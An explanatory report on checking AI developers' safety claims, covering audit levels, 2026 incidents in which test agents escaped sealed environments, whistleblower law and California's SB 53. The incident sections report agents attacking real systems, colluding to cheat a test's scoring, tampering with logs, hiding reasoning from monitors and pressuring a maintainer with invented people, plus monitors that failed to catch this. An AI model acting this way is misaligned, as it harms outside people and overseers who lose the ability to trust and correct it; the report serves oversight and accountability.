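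- AAL-3 continues in the same direction. The auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. This isn't feasible yet either, and the paper calls for research and trials to make it so.

The scale is useful because two audits can reach the same verdict on evidence of very different strength. At AAL-1, "the risk is low" means roughly "low, if what the company told us is true". Only AAL-4 would fully guard against a company that lies. METR's report on the four companies seems to fall between the first two levels, since METR looked at whole companies but relied on them for much of its information.

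Under this proposal, a company could apparently still choose its auditor, but Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A cooling-off period could have kept the former OpenAI employee off METR's report, and would have given the person discussing a job with Anthropic a reason to step aside.

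The paper treats payment by the audited company as a problem and calls for urgent work on alternatives. Evaluators disagree about this. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in established industries do. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

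A company might still replace an auditor it disliked, but an "auditor of auditors" could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, and the government would approve its standards. The threat of losing a licence didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest while factories hired and paid them, so accreditation would probably work better if someone other than the company also chose and paid the auditors.

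Several of the paper's co-authors work at organisations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well and would benefit from more demand for it.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI similar to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before release.

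FINRA is a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. The firms pay for it through fees, but a firm that deals with the public generally has to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel it. A government agency supervises FINRA. If an AI body copied all of this, developers would pay for it together, the body would select the evaluators, and no single developer could dismiss them. That would be much closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

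If the developers copied only the private membership, the result could be worse than having METR. The largest companies could write lenient tests together, and a member that disliked a result could leave. Only a law can make membership compulsory, and Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to find ways to police itself.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it. Developers could no longer refuse to have an evaluator, but the bill wouldn't by itself stop them from choosing a friendly one.

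Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's faults before release but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find and channels for telling the relevant outsiders when a model fails. In May, METR found that agents inside four of the world's leading AI developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but its agreements for the pilot gave it no way to make the developers respond.

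## The 2026 test incidents and what companies said about them

On 21 July 2026, two months after METR published its report on the four companies, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic and AISI soon reported their own incidents. In each case the models acted on real systems that nobody had meant them to touch, so outsiders can compare what developers had written about their models with what the models did.

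| Made public in 2026 | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it; METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour |
| 30 July | Three Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests, the earliest in April | Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure |
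| 4 August | Mythos 5 targeted real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 | AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers |
| 9 September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system in January | Anthropic found it after assembling records for METR |
| 9 October | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies | Anthropic reported it from its own tests and internal use |

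### A search that missed some of the files

Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the break-ins might never have become public without Anthropic's report. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them within a week of starting to look, although it took a rival's disclosure to prompt the search.

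In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

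Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs quickly. In August, gathering transcripts to share with METR led Anthropic to notice that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of them contained the January incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

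This is fairly good evidence, because a search that caught half of such incidents would have found all four only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot. The search also evidently didn't cover AISI's runs of Mythos 5, or it would have found a fifth. And "nothing as serious" didn't rule out the milder cases that Anthropic reported in October.

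### What readers of the system cards could have expected

Anthropic blamed two failings in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic said earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. In its examples, Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

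In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also warned that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, even though it called the model its "best-aligned" yet, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients end up in more dangerous places.

A careful reader of Anthropic's system cards could have predicted the kind of misbehaviour, but not its severity. Anthropic concedes that the incidents were more severe than anything in the cards, and that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested a model on an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted bounds.

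The card's summary of Mythos 5 looks worse in hindsight. In June, Anthropic ranked the model's behaviour above that of nearly every earlier Claude model. In September, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These results don't directly contradict the June ranking, which compared Mythos 5 with earlier models. But Anthropic also called Mythos 5 an outlier on these behaviours, which readers would not have expected from the summary.

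AISI's finding, deep in the card, that Mythos 5 continued sabotage already under way 14% of the time was a better guide to July's events than the executive summary. Anthropic's later experiments also suggested that the model had trouble stopping once it had started. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. AISI's experiment measured something different, however, since it concerned sabotage of safety research.

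There may have been no system card covering the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. System cards can therefore leave out the models that staff are testing with the fewest safeguards. METR's May report was closer to a public warning.

### The government's test of Mythos 5

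According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, found no resulting harm, and published its account a week later.

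AISI openly acknowledged its own part in this. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, it had also given wrong instructions that made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds. But in other runs, the model had what it needed and still misbehaved.

Anthropic's first response focused on testing methods, saying the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By 23 October, the company was also examining the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) considers what the behaviour reveals about Mythos 5's alignment and acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

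AISI published its own analysis the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

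XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters to customers because only better training would make a model behave better in real use.

### The letter to Congress

In its July post, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and, "arguably reasonably", believed it.

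In a letter dated 10 August, twenty-two members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated belief in any way other than reading their reasoning (Office of Greg Casar, 2026). The letter pointed out that Anthropic seemed to be relying on this reasoning, even though its own research had found that such reasoning often omits what actually drives a model's behavior.

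Anthropic replied on 24 August. Mowshowitz, summarising Calvin's complaints, quotes the company's letter to Congress as saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed a security failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September it withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Amodei later agreed Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

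Anthropic's experiments show why the original explanation failed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. The model did abandon its original route when it received a message stating outright that it was on the public internet, so its beliefs had some effect.

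Anthropic still stands by part of the letter's sentence, saying it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. But a model can be misaligned in its means as well as its goals. A member of Congress who read that there was no evidence of "misaligned goals" could easily have concluded that the models had behaved as they should, when the problem was how they carried out the task.

Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions. One of the questions was whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. Anthropic says it discovered the missed transcripts in August, which could have been before or after its 24 August reply. If it already knew about them when it replied, leaving them out was a serious omission.

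### Which errors were honest

Nobody has shown that Anthropic published anything about these incidents that it knew to be false. It said in July that the earliest incident dated from April. That was untrue, but Anthropic seems to have believed it, and it corrected the record after finding one from January.

The July explanation was also probably an honest mistake, though a careless one. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and said its account reflected its current understanding. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic later reran parts of that test, the model carried on attacking in most of the replays, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. Anthropic had warned in July that three isolated cases couldn't support firm conclusions.

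The August letter is harder to excuse. The lawmakers had explained the weakness in the argument two weeks earlier, and by Casar's account Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments in its reply but said very little about the results. Anthropic could accurately have said that it didn't know yet. Instead it presented the more comfortable interpretation as the best one, which looks more selective than mistaken. It may not have finished analysing the experiments, but in that case it had little basis for telling Congress how best to understand the incidents.

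The September report contained a milder case. Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. This was true of the four incidents the report covered, and Anthropic said it was leaving out AISI's. But AISI had reported a month earlier that an agent in its test edited its past activity to look harmless and left messages offering to work with other agents, and that some of those agents used what it had left behind. Anyone who took Anthropic's statement as a description of Claude in general would have been wrong.

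Outsiders have less information about the October cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says they had "minimal real-world impact". The cases included submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so most readers can't check its judgement. But it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, so some people outside the company could contradict it.

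### What METR found at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Though brief, the investigation changed public understanding of the attack. People had believed that one or two agents were involved, but the investigators found that about 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

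About 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs, according to the same investigation.

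OpenAI let the investigators publish these findings, and they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day. It also quarantined the model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, which was a greater sacrifice than issuing a statement.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it did not include the first known signs. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that an internal team noticed the unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. The investigators listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The missed warning also makes it harder to judge what counts as an honest mistake. If OpenAI had said in June that it knew of no such behaviour, its executives might have believed the statement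 while one of its teams had evidence that it was false.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Suppose a company's models cause four serious incidents in a year, and the company has a 5% chance of noticing each one. It has an 81% chance of noticing none of them (0.95⁴). A company with no incidents will also report none, so a clean record barely distinguishes the two. If the first company had a 90% chance of noticing each incident, it would miss all four only once in 10,000 years, and a clean record would be excellent evidence that a company had not had four incidents.

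Before July 2026, Anthropic was probably closer to the first case for tests run in outside partners' environments. It admits that its monitoring largely missed these tests, and that it mostly monitored evaluations in general by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that monitoring had sometimes been disconnected during earlier tests of OpenAI's models.

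This affects earlier judgements that relied on nothing having gone wrong. In March 2026, METR was partly reassured that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An early version of that model had broken into an outside system in January, but nobody knew at the time, so the model's record looked cleaner than it was. METR's reasoning still had some force, because the break-in happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, and misbehaviour during public use might have been easier to notice.

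After OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases like these and investigate the worst in depth, The Decoder reported. A log leaves out any incident that monitoring misses, so a developer that cites a clean record should also publish how often its monitors catch known incidents. Anthropic published some of this information in September. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another new set of monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated.

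## Employees as a check: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that its agents were communicating without permission, almost two months before the public heard about it. Employees can compare what a developer publishes with what its staff know, and unlike METR they already work there. If 200 employees, the minimum under Anthropic's policy, read the full text of one of its risk reports, and each had a 1% chance of speaking out about a sentence they knew to be false, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would speak out (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only ten people knew, the chance would be about 10%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, when in reality they influence one another. But a company can get away with a lie much more easily if few people know about it, or if those who know can't talk.

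### What OpenAI asked its leavers to sign

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read them closely, but outsiders could question his account only because somebody had given the documents to a journalist. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

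Because of those agreements, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the silence of OpenAI's former staff. A reader might until then have taken that silence as mild evidence that the company's safety claims were honest.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo alleged selective reporting but did not identify a false statement.

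Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, also left that May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In 2023, OpenAI had publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, OpenAI never delivered it. The company may have meant the promise when it made it, but without the employees, nobody outside would have known that it was broken.

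In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know much about how dangerous their systems are and how well their protections work, but have little obligation to tell anyone. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other routes have failed. OpenAI agreed that debate was important and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

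The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". In 2024 hardly any laws set safety requirements for advanced models, so an employee could believe that a model might kill thousands of people and still have no legal violation to report.

### The resignations of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

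Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of publishing anything false. In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

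Coxon's warning therefore gives readers little reason to doubt the risk report Anthropic had published the month before, but some reason to doubt that the company's current practices will last. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, though, so he had seen little of how it behaves over time.

Neither company commented immediately. Dario Amodei later said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

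Hubinger's estimate and Anthropic's "low" rating don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods. A 10% chance over ten years averages about 1% a year, and nearly all of that risk could come from models that don't exist yet. Hubinger judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Still, someone who read only the "low" rating would be surprised by what Hubinger, the head of alignment science, expects from later models.

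David Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to know whether published safety documents were accurate. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and left after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he described OpenAI's method as trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and said the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes him from TechCrunch's report. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models going rogue during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

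Robinson does not call any of the 12 reports false in these press accounts. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, and wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. This is only slightly reassuring about OpenAI's honesty, because Robinson wrote the reports himself and would have been accusing himself by calling them false. It is less reassuring about the reports' accuracy, since people who rush from one launch to the next have less time to catch errors in what they publish.

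OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that week, which supports its reply, but shelving one model doesn't answer a complaint about the company's culture.

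Two other researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, left for METR. Their moves give METR people who know from experience how a developer tests its models and who can recognise when a developer's answer leaves something out. They also add to the personal ties that critics fault METR for. Changing jobs is not an allegation that anything is false.

### What staff told Axios about unreleased models

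On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

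These claims are much more specific than Coxon's or Robinson's, because they describe what existing models did in tests. They are also harder to weigh. The sources were anonymous, some of the people in the debate work outside the companies, and two dozen people can't show how common a view is among thousands of employees.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios reported, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

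The sources did not say that a published risk statement was false, and there may not have been one yet for models this new. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic rates those models "low" in that report, readers will know because of the leak to look for an explanation of the containment failures, which they couldn't have learned about from the company's own documents.

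Alan Chan, an outside researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in September that the tests developers publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of where the models have actually been used. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's argument that companies often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing this in the tests that led to the summer's break-ins. Chan did not claim inside knowledge, but employees could say how often safeguards are switched off in ordinary work, and whether those described in a system card were running at the time.

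### How an employee can report a false statement

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written for whistleblowers at companies that build the most advanced AI models. Such a whistleblower might be a member of a developer's risk team who sees test results that contradict a published risk rating of "low".

The employee first needs to know whether the law covers them. SB 53's special protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model leading to injury or death. Someone on the risk team qualifies. Robinson probably would have too, but Coxon probably would not, because he worked on pretraining. Contractors don't qualify.

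The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Because the act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, an employee can report such a statement without having to show that anyone is in danger.

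The employee can take the report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer accused in a report doesn't receive it.

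If the company then punishes the employee, the employee can sue. They have to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop.

Other laws and one proposed law cover different people:

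| Route | Who can use it | What they can report | Where | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of state or federal law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Ban on retaliation |
| EU AI Office's online tool, opened in November 2025 | People with a work connection to a developer of general-purpose models | A suspected breach of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | EU whistleblower rules, which the European Commission said would cover AI Act reports from 2 August 2026 |
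| US securities law | Anyone for tips; employees of listed companies for the main job protections | Suspected fraud on investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); managers | Ban on retaliation, and possible rewards |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law on AI, a security gap that could allow theft of AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Reinstatement and double back pay |

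California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap in SB 53. It protects a pretraining researcher who reasonably believes that a risk statement breaks the ban on false statements and reports it to the attorney general, because the report concerns a suspected breach of state law. The researcher has much less protection when reporting a dangerous model whose risk statement is accurate.

The EU tool lets people anonymously send documents in any official EU language and answer the AI Office's follow-up questions. The underlying EU rules also protect contractors, former staff and job applicants. In some cases they protect people who go public, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. These rights take effect through national laws in Europe, so someone employed in San Francisco may find them hard to enforce.

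Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would help contractors and staff outside California, and it would stop employers from making people sign away these rights or take their claims to private arbitration.

The securities route became more useful to Anthropic's staff when the company went public in November 2026. It is also the only one of these routes that may pay whistleblowers, because the SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

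### The companies' own channels

Since October 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy has allowed staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer responsible for it, or to the board if the complaint concerns that officer. The route to the board matters because that officer helps decide whether each risk report is adequate. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. In July 2024, it had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses.

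OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* the same autumn. The policy provides an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. A published policy shows outsiders what a company promises, but not how many people use it or what happens to those who do.

An internal channel also works only if people recognise that they have something to report. The OpenAI team that noticed its agents' unauthorised messages in May needed someone who would see that the messages were serious and tell the people in charge, rather than protection from retaliation.

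### Where the protection runs out

Most of what employees said in autumn 2026 would have been hard to report under SB 53's danger test. Coxon feared that Anthropic would cut corners later, and Robinson thought OpenAI's culture was careless. Both may be right, but neither described a "specific" danger. The Axios sources came closer with their accounts of models that staff could not contain. But they spoke to a journalist, and SB 53 protects only reports made to the authorities or to people inside the company.

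METR isn't on that list either. SB 53 may not protect an employee who gives METR's evaluators a document without permission, even though they are probably the outsiders best able to understand it. Anthropic could fix this for its own staff by promising that they may show METR anything relevant to a risk report.

Employees can also lose their jobs over confidentiality. Bot Mutiny, citing a Wall Street Journal report, notes that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information in the weeks before Robinson's resignation. TechCrunch reported no link between those departures and the resignation, and a company has legitimate secrets to protect. But employees who see colleagues dismissed may keep quiet about things they could lawfully report, because it is hard for them to judge what they are allowed to disclose.

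Anonymity offers employees little protection when only a few people have seen the evidence. If six employees read a test result and a regulator asks about it a month later, the company has only six people to suspect. Anthropic reduced the number of staff guaranteed the full text of its risk reports, which made leaks less likely but also made it easier to guess who had reported a false statement in them.

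Money also weakens employees as a check, because part of their pay comes in shares that they receive only if they stay long enough. Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised equally. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes him more credible, but few people will do the same. A law against retaliation can help employees who are dismissed for reporting, but not those who resign because they can't accept the risk.

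### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. Safety-minded employees' work and reputations help a company look responsible, and the company would find it harder to build and sell its models without them. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Someone has to be the first to reject that reasoning. Resignations can also bring out information. Coxon's prompted Hubinger to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

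But the employees most likely to leave are also the most likely to object to a false statement. Suppose 200 employees read a risk report in full. Twenty care a lot about safety and would each have a 10% chance of exposing a known falsehood, while the other 180 would each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them would expose it is about 90%. If the 20 leave and people like the other 180 replace them, that chance drops to about 18%.

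Those numbers hold only if the 20 would really speak out. If each had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, perhaps because they held shares or feared dismissal, the whole group would have a 24% chance of exposing the falsehood, and losing the 20 would make little difference. Better protection for whistleblowers therefore strengthens the case for staying.

People who leave can still describe what they saw, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Robinson can say a lot about how OpenAI wrote its safety reports up to 2026, but will soon be able to say much less about the current ones. Researchers who move to METR, as Benton and Engels did, may keep using more of what they know, but there they would see only what a developer agrees to show them.

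Outsiders can better judge a developer's risk statements if safety-minded employees stay in jobs where they see the full evidence, provided they are willing to report a falsehood. Employees who know they would never report one help outsiders little by staying. Bengio could still be right overall, since slowing a dangerous race might matter more than keeping potential witnesses inside the companies.

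## California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

An employee who reports a false risk statement can achieve little unless the statement breaks a law. In California, such a statement can violate SB 53, which bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it.

The act lets companies decide how to manage the risk but requires them to publish their methods and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims, and argues that California still has to strengthen the checking. One person who worked on the report is now at Anthropic, another is now at OpenAI, and a third is now at the state office that receives the companies' filings.

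### Whom the law covers and what they must publish

The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets fines only for large ones.

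The ban uses essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk as the act's whistleblower rules, with its floor of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
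- evade the control of its developer or user

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as damage. It also excludes many harms that system cards discuss, so a developer that lied about how its model handles conversations about self-harm would not break this law, though it might break others.

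| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework explaining danger thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and internal use of models | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report with basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The public |
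| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | In the transparency report | The public |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | The same office, in confidence |

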